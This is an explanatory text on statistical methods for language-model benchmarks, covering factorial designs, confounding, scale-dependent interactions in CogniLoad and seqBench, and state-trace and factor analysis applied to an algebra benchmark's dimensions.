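The 46-configuration design would be the simplest way to extend a benchmark like Patil and colleagues'. At 50 items per configuration, it needs 2,300 items, about half as many as they used.

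Fractional designs run only a chosen part of the full design. They can work because most of a full design goes towards estimating complicated interactions, which are usually small. *Fractional factorial designs*, a set of lecture notes, points out that with five dimensions, half of the experiment estimates interactions among three or more dimensions. With nine dimensions, 466 of the 511 effects are of this kind.

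A full design also needs fewer items than its 512 configurations suggest, because every item helps estimate every effect. With one item per configuration, the estimate of each dimension's effect compares 256 items at its high level with 256 at its low level. A one-at-a-time design that spreads 512 items over ten configurations compares only about 51 items with 51, so its estimates are less precise. However, the full design estimates each dimension's average effect across easy and hard settings of the others, which may differ a lot from its effect at the baseline.

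The developer also has to choose the high levels carefully. If each one alone halves accuracy and the effects multiply, a model will solve 0.2% of the items with all nine dimensions raised, and it will fail every item in many configurations. If each one alone reduces accuracy by a twentieth, the model will still solve 63% of the items with all nine raised.

None of these designs would work with the algebra benchmark's nine dimensions as they stand. In its nested expressions, depth always equals chain length, so no item can be high on one and low on the other. A developer could start with dimensions that can be set separately, such as the number of branches, the number of operations inside each branch and the number of digits. Two levels of each make eight configurations. Expression length would still vary, but only because of those settings.

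### How a fraction confuses effects

Statisticians call two effects *confounded*, or aliased, when a design can't separate them. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an extreme case with four runs of a chemical process. The two hotter runs both use less catalyst, so nobody can tell whether the temperature or the catalyst changed the yield. A benchmark setting that changes several difficulty dimensions at once causes the same problem.

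Fractional designs deliberately include a milder form of confounding. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, part of a handbook by NIST, the US standards institute, describes a common method for three dimensions. The experimenter writes each dimension's low level as −1 and its high level as +1, then sets the third dimension to the product of the first two. This takes four configurations instead of eight, but the effect of the third dimension can't be separated from the interaction between the other two.

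Suppose the small generator varies the number of products, the number of digits in each factor, and whether the item contains a subtraction. The recipe includes a subtraction when the other two dimensions are both low or both high. A model then gets these scores:

| Products | Digits | Subtraction | Score | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 70% | 70 | 90 − 20 |
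| 10 | 1 | No | 65% | 70 − 5 | 90 − 25 |
| 2 | 2 | No | 65% | 70 − 5 | 90 − 25 |
| 10 | 2 | Yes | 20% | 70 − 5 − 5 − 40 | 90 − 25 − 25 − 20 |

In explanation A, subtraction has no effect, while extra products and extra digits each lower the score by 5 points, and by a further 40 when they occur together. In explanation B, there is no interaction, and subtraction lowers the score by 20 points. Both explanations fit all four scores exactly. If the developer assumes that interactions are negligible, they will choose B and may look for a problem with subtraction that doesn't exist.

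Testing one more configuration would distinguish A from B. With two one-digit products and no subtraction, the model should score 70% under A and 90% under B. A developer can therefore reasonably start with a small fraction of the configurations, as long as they can add more when the result is ambiguous.

### CogniLoad's design and regression

CogniLoad, the benchmark of puzzles about people whose clothes and locations change, has a full factorial design. It combines five levels of intrinsic difficulty d, four of length N and seven of the share ρ (rho) of relevant statements, for 140 configurations. Kaiser and colleagues gave 13 open-weight models 100 puzzles per configuration, or 14,000 each. Nine other models, including the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, got 10 per configuration, or 1,400 each.

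They summarized each model's results with a logistic regression:

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β_d·d + β_N·log₁₀N + β_ρ·ρ + β_ρ²·ρ²)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, using the same S-shaped curve as the Rasch model. The sum inside the brackets is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to success rates of 50%, 88% and 98%. The squared term lets accuracy dip at intermediate shares and rise again, and it significantly improved the fit for 18 of the 22 models.

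For GPT-5 the fitted log-odds are

17.34 − 0.39d − 5.11·log₁₀N − 7.04ρ + 5.62ρ²

For a puzzle with d = 5 and 100 statements, half of them relevant, this gives log-odds of 3.06, or a 95.5% chance of success. Raising d from 1 to 10 divides the odds by about 33, and making the puzzle ten times longer divides them by about 166. Greater difficulty and greater length each significantly lowered accuracy in all 22 models.

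Kaiser and colleagues then calculated the level of each dimension at which they predict 50% accuracy. They set the log-odds to zero, put the other dimensions at their averages (d = 5.2, ρ = 0.5 and an average log₁₀N of 1.85), and solved for the remaining one. For length, this gives

N₅₀ = 10^[−(β₀ + 5.2·β_d + 0.5·β_ρ + 0.25·β_ρ²) / β_N]

GPT-5's thresholds are 383 statements and an intrinsic difficulty of 14.8. Both lie outside the tested range, which ends at 250 statements and d = 10, so they are accurate only if the curve keeps its shape beyond that range. For the weakest models, the difficulty threshold is negative. A puzzle can't have a negative number of people, so this means only that these models never reach 50% at an average length.

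A threshold also applies only to the chosen levels of the other dimensions. If we put other values of d into the same equation, GPT-5's length threshold changes a lot:

| Intrinsic difficulty | Length at which the equation predicts 50% |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 800 statements |
| 5.2 (the average) | 383 |
| 10 | About 165 |

This happens even though the equation contains no interaction. Harder puzzles start with lower log-odds, so fewer statements bring the log-odds to zero. A profile that lists a single failure threshold for each dimension is incomplete unless it also states the levels of the other dimensions, whether or not the dimensions interact.

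### The interactions found in 2026

The regression assumes that the effects of difficulty and length add up on the log-odds scale. The usual test adds an interaction term, β_dN·d·log₁₀N. If β_dN is clearly negative, difficulty and length together lower accuracy more than their separate effects predict, so their effects are *super-additive*.

The 2025 preprint left interactions for later work. Kaiser and colleagues report on the poster for the 2026 conference version that the effects of difficulty and length were super-additive (larger together than the sum of their separate effects) in 17 of the 22 models. Greater difficulty also increased the harm from distractors. They detected no interactions for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, which they describe as "consistent with near-separable processing".

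The result for the 17 models rests on a lot of data, but lucky guesses could explain part of it. At d = 1 each attribute has three possible values, while at d = 10 it has about eleven. Suppose a model can work out 80% of short puzzles and 10% of long ones, whatever their difficulty, and guesses the rest:

| | Short puzzles | Long puzzles | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at d = 1 | 87% | 40% | 2.3 |
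| Score at d = 10 | 82% | 18% | 3.0 |

Length seems to lower accuracy more at d = 10, although by construction difficulty does not affect what the model can work out. GPT-5 and o3 would show less of this distortion because they rarely have to guess. Kaiser and colleagues could check for it by fitting a regression whose lower limit at each level of d is the chance of a lucky guess instead of zero.

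The same problem affects the charts in their preprint. They observe that the dip at intermediate shares of relevant statements deepens as puzzles get harder and flattens as they get longer. But at 250 statements most models score 20–30%, and guessing would give about 19% on average, so the curves may be flat because the scores have little room to fall.

### Scores near the maximum

A model that solves almost everything also gives little information about interactions. GPT-5 made only 105 errors in 1,400 puzzles, 84 of them at the greatest length. o3 made 147 errors, 112 of them at that length. The published error counts don't cover every configuration, but they are enough to work out limits for GPT-5 in the most important ones. Each row covers 70 puzzles.

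| Difficulty | Statements | GPT-5's errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 or 1 | At least 98% |
| 10 | 20 | 0 or 1 | At least 98% |
| 1 | 250 | 0 or 1 | At least 98% |
| 10 | 250 | 29 to 50 | 29–59% |

The lower limit of 29 in the last row comes from puzzles in which GPT-5 hit the token limit. This happened 32 times, always at 250 statements, and 29 of those were at d = 10.

The interaction is very large in percentage points. Difficulty or length alone barely lowers GPT-5's score, but together they lower it by at least 39 points. GPT-5 does not stay well within the token limit on these puzzles, although the poster says it does. The limit may account for part of the interaction, since only very long responses reach it.

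The additive regression still fits these results. With half the statements relevant, it predicts 99.97%, 99.1%, 93% and 28% for the four rows. Averaged over all seven shares, it predicts about 39 errors in the last row, well within the possible range. On the log-odds scale, the drop from 99.97% to 99.1% is 3.5 units, the same size as the drop from 93% to 28%.

Ruling out an interaction requires distinguishing 99.97% accuracy from 99.1%, and 70 puzzles per row are too few to do that. At 20 statements, GPT-5 made one error in 350 puzzles. That is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 63, a range of more than five units of log-odds, so an interaction of one or two units could easily go undetected.

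The smaller number of puzzles also makes interactions harder to detect in GPT-5 and o3 than in the open-weight models. This can't be the whole explanation, because at least four of the 17 models that showed an interaction were also tested on only 1,400 puzzles. High accuracy matters more, because a puzzle that a model solves half the time gives about 25 times as much information about the model's log-odds of success as one it solves 99% of the time. To test whether difficulty and length interact in a strong model, a developer should choose levels for the factorial design where the model scores roughly 20–80%, and allow enough tokens for it to finish.

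### The same scores on three scales

GPT-5's results show a large interaction in percentage points but no detectable interaction in log-odds. Both calculations are correct, because an interaction is a departure from the result predicted from the separate effects, and that prediction depends on the scale.

Suppose a model scores 90% at the baseline, 45% when either of two dimensions is high, and 22.5% when both are.

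| Scale | Effect of one dimension alone | Prediction for both | What the actual 22.5% means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | Lose 45 points | 0% | Less harmful together than predicted |
| Logarithm of accuracy | Accuracy halves | 22.5% | No interaction |
| Log-odds | Odds fall to an eleventh | 7% | Less harmful together than predicted |

For the last row, 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and 45% to odds of 9 to 11, so the odds are divided by 11. Dividing by 11 again gives odds of 9 to 121, or a probability of 9/130 (6.9%).

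Some interactions are less sensitive to the choice of scale. Without an interaction, the model that scored 95%, 90%, 90% and 30% would have scored 81–85% instead of 30%, depending on the scale, so it has an interaction on all three scales. Reversals are even less sensitive. In the study of number series, multiplication was harder than addition with whole numbers but easier with fractions, and this reversal remains on any scale that gives higher accuracy a higher value. When an effect changes only in size, a developer who reports an interaction has to name the scale and explain the choice.

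### When a logarithmic scale is the natural choice

The choice of scale can follow from how the errors arise. In the earlier calculation for D8 chains, errors were independent and any one of them spoiled the answer, so the chance of success was the product of the chances of success at each step. The logarithm of that product is a sum, so two dimensions that each add their own steps have additive effects on log accuracy.

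Ramezanali and colleagues found evidence for this kind of process in seqBench, their benchmark of routes through mazes. They ran each model five times on every maze and fitted a decay curve to its success rate at each solution length L:

P(L) = exp(−L / L₀)

L₀ is the length at which success falls to 1/e, or about 37%. It was 85.7 actions for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama 3.2 3B. If errors are independent, Gemini gets each action right 98.8% of the time and Llama 54% of the time. On a log scale, this curve is a straight line, and the measured success rates were close to that line. Ramezanali and colleagues cautiously conclude that errors may accumulate with some independence at each step.

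seqBench's scoring suits this model well because an answer counts only if the whole sequence of actions matches the solution. A language model therefore can't recover from an error, and it has almost no chance of guessing a long route. On CogniLoad, a language model that gets confused about somebody's socks can still answer correctly if a later statement gives that person new ones, and a lucky guess is fairly likely. We therefore shouldn't expect accuracy on CogniLoad to decay exponentially towards zero.

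Even in seqBench, a logarithmic scale removes the interaction only if the second dimension adds a separate risk. It could instead make every step riskier. Adding distracting facts lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from just over 70% to about 20% on routes of 40 to 60 actions. Perhaps the distractors make it misread the maze at the start, which would multiply the success rate by the same factor at any length. Or they might raise the error rate at each action, in which case L₀ falls and longer routes suffer more. Starting from 70% and 20% at 50 actions, the two explanations predict very different results on short routes:

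| | No distractors, 10 actions | Full distractors, 10 actions | Interaction on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One separate risk | 93% | 27% | No |
| More risk at every action | 93% | 72% | Yes |

Ramezanali and colleagues tested distractors at only one range of lengths, so their published results can't show which of these explanations is correct. Measuring L₀ at several noise levels would distinguish between them.

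They did combine distractors with shuffling, which puts the facts in random order. They report that the two together could be worse than either alone, but this doesn't establish an interaction, since two harmful effects that simply add up would give the same result. Shuffling alone had very little effect, so a large additional drop when distractors are present would be an interaction. To test for one, they need to compare the combined score with the score predicted from the separate ones.

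The second row of the table also suggests another explanation for the pattern in CogniLoad. Suppose a model makes errors at a constant rate per statement, any error makes the answer wrong, and the rate is four times as high on difficult puzzles as on easy ones. This ignores guesses and recoveries, but it shows how the regression would behave. The strong model in the table has error rates per statement of 0.01% on easy puzzles and 0.04% on difficult ones, and the weaker model has rates of 0.1% and 0.4%.

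| Puzzle | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 20 statements | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Difficult, 20 statements | 99.2% | 92.3% |
| Easy, 250 statements | 97.5% | 77.9% |
| Difficult, 250 statements: additive prediction in log-odds | 90.8% | 46.1% |
| Difficult, 250 statements: actual | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Both models work the same way, but a regression in log-odds would show a clear interaction in the weaker one and almost none in the stronger one. Quadrupling the error rate lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by nearly the same amount at any puzzle length when errors are rare, but by more on long puzzles when errors are common.

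The lack of a detectable interaction in GPT-5 and o3 is therefore weak evidence that they process difficulty and length separately. Comparing them with weaker models at matched accuracy would give stronger evidence, for example by giving the strong models longer puzzles until both groups solve about the same share. If developers publish the number of correct answers for each configuration, other researchers can recalculate the interactions on whichever scale fits their explanation of the errors.

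## What it shows when a model fails on one dimension and not another

Factorial designs show how dimensions combine in the items given to one model. To find out whether two dimensions test different abilities, developers usually compare several models. If a model does well on one dimension and badly on another, the two may test different abilities. Patil and colleagues conclude that this is true of D4 (the number of products to add up) and D5 (the number of operations inside each of two branches).

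### The argument from Llama 3 8B

Their argument has three premises:

1. Llama 3 8B does as well as the other six models on D4.
2. It fails earlier than the others on D5, scoring 17% at three operations per branch, where they all score 100%.
3. If one ability determined both scores, a model that did worse than the others on D5 would also do worse on D4.

Different abilities would then determine the two scores. Patil and colleagues call this contrast "the clearest empirical confirmation that the two dimensions are genuinely independent".

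The published scores support the premise about D5. The premise about D4 is also true, but it tells us little about Llama 3 8B, because no model could have stood out. All seven score 100% up to 12 products and 0% from 30 products on, and they could do so even if their abilities differed widely. Llama 3 8B's equal score on D4 and worse score on D5 therefore don't show that the two dimensions require different abilities.

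Tests on D4 could easily miss such differences. The article puts the collapse between 20 and 30 products in one passage and between 15 and 25 in another. If Llama 3 8B's limit were 16 products and Qwen3 235B's were 24, both would still score 100% at 12 and 0% at 30. On D5, Llama 3 8B's limit lies between two and three operations per branch, and Qwen3 235B's lies between five and twelve. These results could all come from a single ability that raises a model's limit on both dimensions.

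Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, use a barometer whose needle sometimes sticks to illustrate the general problem. The barometer is still useful because the needle moves up only when the pressure has risen, but the pressure can also change while the needle stays still. Similarly, equal scores on D4 don't show equal ability.

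The premise that one ability would produce the same ranking on both dimensions is therefore false whenever one of them is more sensitive to differences between models. The argument would also make any dimension on which one model fails early count as independent of D4, because all the models tie on D4. Even a second version of D4 would count as independent of the first if it had a level for every number of products from 12 to 30 and Llama 3 8B failed first. Since the D4 scores barely separate the models, they can't show that D4 tests a different ability from any other dimension.

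### Kinds of dissociation

Psychologists face the same problem when they study people with brain injuries. In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words may simply be harder to read, so this pattern doesn't show that the brain has a separate system for each kind.

Researchers therefore distinguish several patterns. The definitions below follow *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) and *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003), with AI models in place of experimental conditions. Each pair of numbers gives a model's scores on two tasks.

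| Pattern | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | One model does better on both tasks | A: 90%, 80%; B: 60%, 50% |
| Single dissociation | The models differ on one task and tie on the other | A: 90%, 80%; B: 90%, 50% |
| Double dissociation | Each model does better than the other on one task | A: 90%, 50%; B: 60%, 80% |
| Reversed association | One pair of models shows an association, and another pair shows a double dissociation | A: 90%, 50%; B: 60%, 80%; C: 50%, 40% |

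In the last row, A does better than C on both tasks, while A and B each win one.

A famous double dissociation involves two patients, HM and KF. After brain surgery, HM could still repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Psychologists at the time believed that information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory. HM's case is compatible with this belief, since long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs and something more, but KF's case isn't, and it moved researchers towards models with a second route into long-term memory.

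The comparison has to be between patients on the same task. Suppose that mild damage to a single system hardly affects task 1 and severe damage ruins it, while task 2 declines steadily with damage:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient with severe damage | 10% | 30% |

One patient is better at task 1 than at task 2, and the other is better at task 2 than at task 1. The patient with mild damage does better than the other on both tasks, and damage to a single system explains all four scores, so this is not a true double dissociation.

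Patil and colleagues compare D4 and D2 (the depth of nested brackets) in this way. They note that a model can fail at depth 7 while handling 12 products, and conclude that the two accuracy curves are "not interchangeable". But every model handles 12 products, and every model except Qwen3 235B fails at depth 7, so the difference shows only that sums of 12 products are easier than expressions of depth 7.

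Their control for counting has the same weakness. A model that solves an exponentiation but gets the matching sum of identical terms wrong shows only a single dissociation, like the patient who can read only common words.

### State-trace analysis

Donald Bamber introduced a more careful method, *state-trace analysis*, in 1979. It tests whether a single latent ability could explain the scores on two tasks without assuming anything about how hard the tasks are. It works as follows:

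1. Choose two tasks and a score for each, such as average accuracy over the same set of levels for every model.
2. Draw one point for each model, with its score on one task along the horizontal axis and its score on the other along the vertical axis.
3. Go through the points from left to right and check whether the height ever falls.
4. If it never falls, one ability is enough to explain the scores. If it falls by more than chance would explain, one ability isn't enough, provided that both scores rise with ability.

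Psychologists usually plot one point per experimental condition, such as a different amount of time pressure. Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, adapted the method to differences between people, a use closer to comparing AI models.

Here are five invented models with their scores on long sums and nested brackets:

| Model | Long sums | Nested brackets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
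| A | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| D | 90 | 85 | 175 |
| E | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Models A to D lie on one rising curve, which bends because long sums separate the weaker models better and nested brackets separate the stronger ones. A single ability explains all eight scores, but a developer who looked only at C and D would see a gap of 10 points on sums and 45 on brackets, and might conclude that D has a special ability with brackets.

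Model E does not fit the curve. It scores 40 on sums, which is between the scores of A and B. If one ability determined both scores, E's score on nested brackets would also be between theirs, from 5 to 10, but it is 60. E does worse than B on sums and better on brackets, which is a double dissociation.

If scores on two tasks depend on a single ability, and neither score ever falls as that ability rises, then a model that scores higher than another on one task must have more of the ability. It therefore can't score lower on the other task, so a double dissociation is impossible.

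Ashby and Bamber also prove the converse, that one ability can reproduce the scores exactly if there are no double dissociations. Their proof defines ability as the total of the two scores. Among models A to D, both scores rise with the total. The same is true of any set without double dissociations, because a model with a higher total but a lower score on one task must have a higher score on the other, which is a double dissociation. Model E has a higher total than B but a lower score on sums, so this definition of ability doesn't work when E is included.

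A single dissociation is therefore always consistent with one underlying ability. All seven models tie at every level of D4 for which Patil and colleagues report scores, so no model beats another on D4 and loses to it on D5, and one ability can reproduce those results exactly.

State-trace analysis uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the same result for percentages and log-odds. A correlation depends on more than the order and can mislead about whether one ability explains the scores. The scores of models A to D have a correlation of 0.88 and fit one ability perfectly. In an example from Titz, moving one of six points off the curve lowers the correlation only from 0.96 to 0.89, but a single latent variable can no longer explain the data.

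With real data, chance can push a point off the curve. A common test finds the closest set of scores that lies on a rising curve, then simulates experiments from it to see how often chance alone would produce a misfit as large as the real one. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, applied this test to nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning that other researchers had cited as evidence for two mental processes. Much of the evidence on reasoning and most of the evidence on category learning was compatible with a single curve.

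Some results do depart from a single curve. Jarvis, Keage and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, tested whether judging what other people think and judging what they feel are separate abilities. They reanalysed two influential studies that had reported single dissociations between the two, and a single curve fitted the data from each. In one of these studies, young adults had done better than two groups of older adults at judging thoughts but not feelings. The plot for that study has only three points, so the fit is weak evidence for a single ability. Jarvis and colleagues then analysed 114 older adults' answers about filmed conversations, with many more conditions, and the points clearly departed from a single curve in all three comparisons.

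### What a double dissociation proves

The conclusion that one ability isn't enough to explain both scores depends on the assumption that neither score falls as ability rises. Ashby and Bamber describe a case where this assumption fails, in which people learn to sort objects into categories. In one task, only one feature of the objects matters, and in the other, that feature and a second one matter equally. As people pay more attention to the first feature, they keep getting better at the one-feature task. On the two-feature task, they improve until their attention is evenly divided, and then they get worse. A change in how people divide their attention can therefore produce a double dissociation, even if nothing else varies.

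Something similar could happen with language models. Writing out more steps might help with nested brackets, but on long sums it might use up the output limit. Kadlec and van Rooij give a mathematical example that fits this case. If w is the amount of writing, it brings a benefit of w on both tasks and a penalty of w² on long sums only.

| Amount of writing, w | Nested brackets: w | Long sums: w − w² |
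|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores are points on an arbitrary scale, not percentages. Both rise from the first row to the second, but from the second to the third, one rises and the other falls. This is a reversed association, even though w alone determines both scores. Kadlec and van Rooij treat the benefit and the cost as two processes, and their example shows that a reversed association can occur even when one process completely determines the other.

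Researchers who study brain injuries also assume, according to Davies, that all healthy minds have the same basic structure and that an injury can remove parts of it but not add new ones. These assumptions are harder to defend for AI models. Language models from different companies are not damaged copies of one original, so if two of them show a double dissociation, one may have learned a method that the other lacks.

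A single rising curve doesn't prove that there is only one ability, either. Liu and Jia (2022) explain in *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* that several latent variables can produce the same curve if they vary together. Training larger models on more data may improve counting and nesting at the same time, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

Psychologists disagree most about what the method shows about separate mental systems. Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, objected that the reanalysis by Stephens and colleagues provided no evidence for or against separate systems. Ashby and Bamber later supported this objection with a proof. They call a model of the mind a single system if changing any part of it affects both tasks. Any plot that a single-system model can produce could also come from a model with several systems,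 and vice versa, unless the plot has a perfectly flat or vertical stretch. A perfectly flat stretch would rule out a single system, but distinguishing it from a slight slope takes a very large sample. D4 doesn't help, because its scores are flat only where they have reached 100% or 0%.

The two sides largely agree that state-trace analysis can show how many quantities vary, if its assumptions hold. Hans-Lukas Teuber expected more from double dissociation when he introduced the term in 1955 and described it as what "conclusive proof" of separate functions required. Davies lists other possible explanations for a double dissociation. Two tasks may share most of their components, or use all the same components in different amounts, or there may be no separate components at all. For example, one patient might see well at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and another might show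 the opposite pattern, although both positions belong to one continuous visual field. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports a study of a simple electrical system with systematically damaged parts, and argues that double dissociations usually don't reveal a system's modules.

Davies concludes that a double dissociation, like other evidence, can make one explanation more likely than another without proving it. This seems right for benchmarks too. A double dissociation between two models is a good reason to think that they differ in more than one way. But it doesn't show that the two dimensions are independent, whether that means that scores on them are unrelated across models or that different mechanisms produce the failures.

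### Nested brackets and repeated addition

In the algebra benchmark, comparing D7 and D2 gives better evidence than comparing D4 and D5. Claude 3.5 Haiku does better than Qwen3 235B on D7, which requires adding many identical numbers, but worse on D2, which requires working through nested brackets.

| Items | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, depth 5 | 67% | 100% |
| Nested brackets, depth 7 | 0% | 67% |
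| Identical terms, up to 300 | 100% at every level | Drops sharply at 25 or 60 terms |

Each row compares the two models on the same items, so the pattern can't arise just because one dimension is harder than the other. If both scores rise with ability, a difference in a single ability can't explain the pattern either.

DeepSeek V3 does better than Llama 3 8B on both dimensions, so the results also include a reversed association. DeepSeek V3 still solves some items at depth 6, where Llama 3 8B solves none, and it stays above 50% up to 60 identical terms, where Llama 3 8B is at zero. This rules out a simple trade-off in which whatever helps a model on one dimension always hurts it on the other.

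The article's main text and appendix give different answers on whether Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3 does better on nested brackets. If the main text is right, Claude 3.5 Haiku does better on both dimensions, and the pair shows an association. If the appendix is right, the pair shows another double dissociation. Patil and colleagues could settle this by publishing the raw scores. The comparison with Qwen3 235B holds either way, since that model is the last to fail on depth in both places, but it does depend on how many items each score is based on, which is also unclear from the article.

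### Counting or a change of strategy

If the models do differ in two ways, the second difference is still unknown. Patil and colleagues interpret D7 as a test of counting, but Claude 3.5 Haiku probably multiplied instead of adding the numbers one by one. So the second ability may be spotting that a sum can be rewritten, rather than counting.

Test-takers often solve a task in a way its designer didn't intend. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, describe an experiment in which people judge whether a briefly shown shape was a square or a diamond. A participant might learn to watch one spot on the screen and answer "square" whenever it flickers. The score then measures how well that person detects flicker, and a dissociation from another task would not be evidence about how well they see shapes.

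With D7, however, rewriting the sum doesn't remove the need to count. A model that replaces 5+5+5+… with a multiplication still has to know whether there are 150 fives or 149. There are at least three ways in which Claude 3.5 Haiku could have come out ahead:

- It may count long rows of identical numbers better than the other models.
- The other models may count equally well but try to keep a running total, and lose track of it.
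- It may estimate the number of terms and round it. The five highest levels have 60, 100, 150, 200 and 300 terms, so a rounded estimate could often be exactly right.

A change of strategy could make the double dissociation compatible with a single ability. Qwen3 235B is much better than Claude 3.5 Haiku at adding up long rows of different numbers. Perhaps Qwen3 235B also adds identical numbers one by one because that usually works for it, while Claude 3.5 Haiku takes the shortcut because it can't rely on adding them. Being better at addition would then lower the score on D7, which would violate the assumption behind state-trace analysis. This seems less likely than a second difference between the models, but we can't rule it out from the scores alone.

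The quickest check would be to read the models' step-by-step solutions. A multiplication should be easy to spot, although the answer may not show how the model found the number of terms. New items could separate the explanations further:

| Change to the D7 items | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|
| Ask only how many terms there are | If Claude 3.5 Haiku counts better, it keeps its lead |
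| Tell every model to count the terms and multiply | If the others only failed to spot the rewrite, they catch up |
| Use 137 or 283 terms and require exact answers | If Claude 3.5 Haiku rounds an estimate, its accuracy collapses |

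## Counting independent dimensions from the scores of many models

A double dissociation can show that two models differ in more than one way, but it can't show how many. To estimate that number, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each task, then analyse the correlations between all the columns at once.

### Principal components

Suppose a large number of models have taken four tasks, with these invented correlations:

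| | Long sums | Counting | Nested brackets | Chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long sums | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Counting | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nested brackets | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Chains | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Models that do well on one task tend to do well on all of them, but scores correlate especially strongly between the first two tasks and between the last two.

The researcher first rescales each task's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the total variance across the four tasks is 4. A *principal component* is a weighted sum of a model's four rescaled scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component has the weights that make this sum vary most across models. Each later component has the weights that make the sum vary most while keeping it uncorrelated with all earlier components.

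| Component | Weights, in the order above | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: overall performance | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.6 | 65% |
| 2: flat sums against nested expressions | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 3: long sums against counting | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 4: brackets against chains | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.2 | 5% |

The first two components contain 90% of the variation, so two numbers per model describe this table almost as well as four.

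### Factor analysis

*Factor analysis* explains the scores by unobserved factors, which are latent abilities like the one in the Rasch model, whereas principal components only redescribe the scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors, with weights called *loadings*, plus a remainder specific to that task. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer factor analysis because a principal component mixes the shared part of the scores with the remainders, so one unusual task can dominate it.

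If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings. Multiplying the two correlations within the pairs should then give the same result as multiplying two correlations across the pairs (long sums with brackets, counting with chains), because both results are the product of the same four loadings. For the four invented tasks, the first result is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so one factor can't account for these correlations.

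Two factors are enough to reproduce the table if each pair of tasks has its own factor, with loadings of 0.89, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Tasks in the same pair then correlate at 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.8, and tasks in different pairs at half that. Three uncorrelated factors, one general and one for each pair, also reproduce the table if all loadings are 0.63. Each shared factor contributes 0.63 × 0.63 = 0.4, so tasks in the same pair, which share two factors, correlate at 0.8, and tasks in different pairs, which share only the general factor, correlate at 0.4. Both descriptions fit the correlations exactly, so we can't use the correlations to determine whether there are "really" two factors or three.

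### Effective dimensionality

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, avoid choosing a number of factors. They calculate the *effective dimensionality* of a table of scores:

(Σ s_i²)² / Σ s_i⁴

Here s_i² is the variance of component i. For the invented tasks, the result is

(2.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2)² / (2.6² + 1.0² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 16 / 7.84 = 2.04

The result would be 1 if one component contained all the variance, and 4 if all four had equal shares. For two rescaled tasks with correlation r, the formula simplifies to 2 / (1 + r²). The scores of the invented models A to D in the discussion of state-trace analysis had a correlation of 0.88, which gives 1.13, although a single ability explained them perfectly. Sha and Zhao therefore treat the number as an upper bound on how many separate directions the models differ in.

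Chance correlations lower the number when there are few models. If all the scores are pure noise, the expected value for T tasks and N models is about

TN / (T + N)

For the nine dimensions and seven models in the algebra benchmark, the expected value is 63 / 16, or 3.9. Even if the nine dimensions were unrelated in general, they would look like about four with seven models, because two unrelated sets of seven scores can easily have a correlation anywhere between −0.75 and +0.75. Seven models therefore could not confirm nine independent dimensions, whatever their scores. Reaching an expected value of 8.1 would take 81 models. A value close to 1, however, would be evidence against independence even with seven models.

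Seven models are also too few to test a narrower claim by Patil and colleagues, that a model's results on D2, D4, D5 and D8 predict almost nothing about its result on D7, the counting dimension. With so few models, four columns of random numbers would on average explain 4/6 of the variation in D7, so we can't reliably measure how much the real results predict.

### What 22 benchmarks have in common

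Sha and Zhao applied the formula to 22 benchmarks, using more than 8,400 model evaluations. The table shows four of them.

| Benchmark | Items or scores | Models | Effective dimensionality | Value for noise | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1,000 | 109 | 1.5 | 98 | 81% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (six benchmark scores) | 6 | 4,576 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 76% |
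| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 500 | 134 | 7.9 | 106 | 34% |
| BigCodeBench-complete (writing code) | 1,140 | 153 | 28.9 | 135 | 17% |

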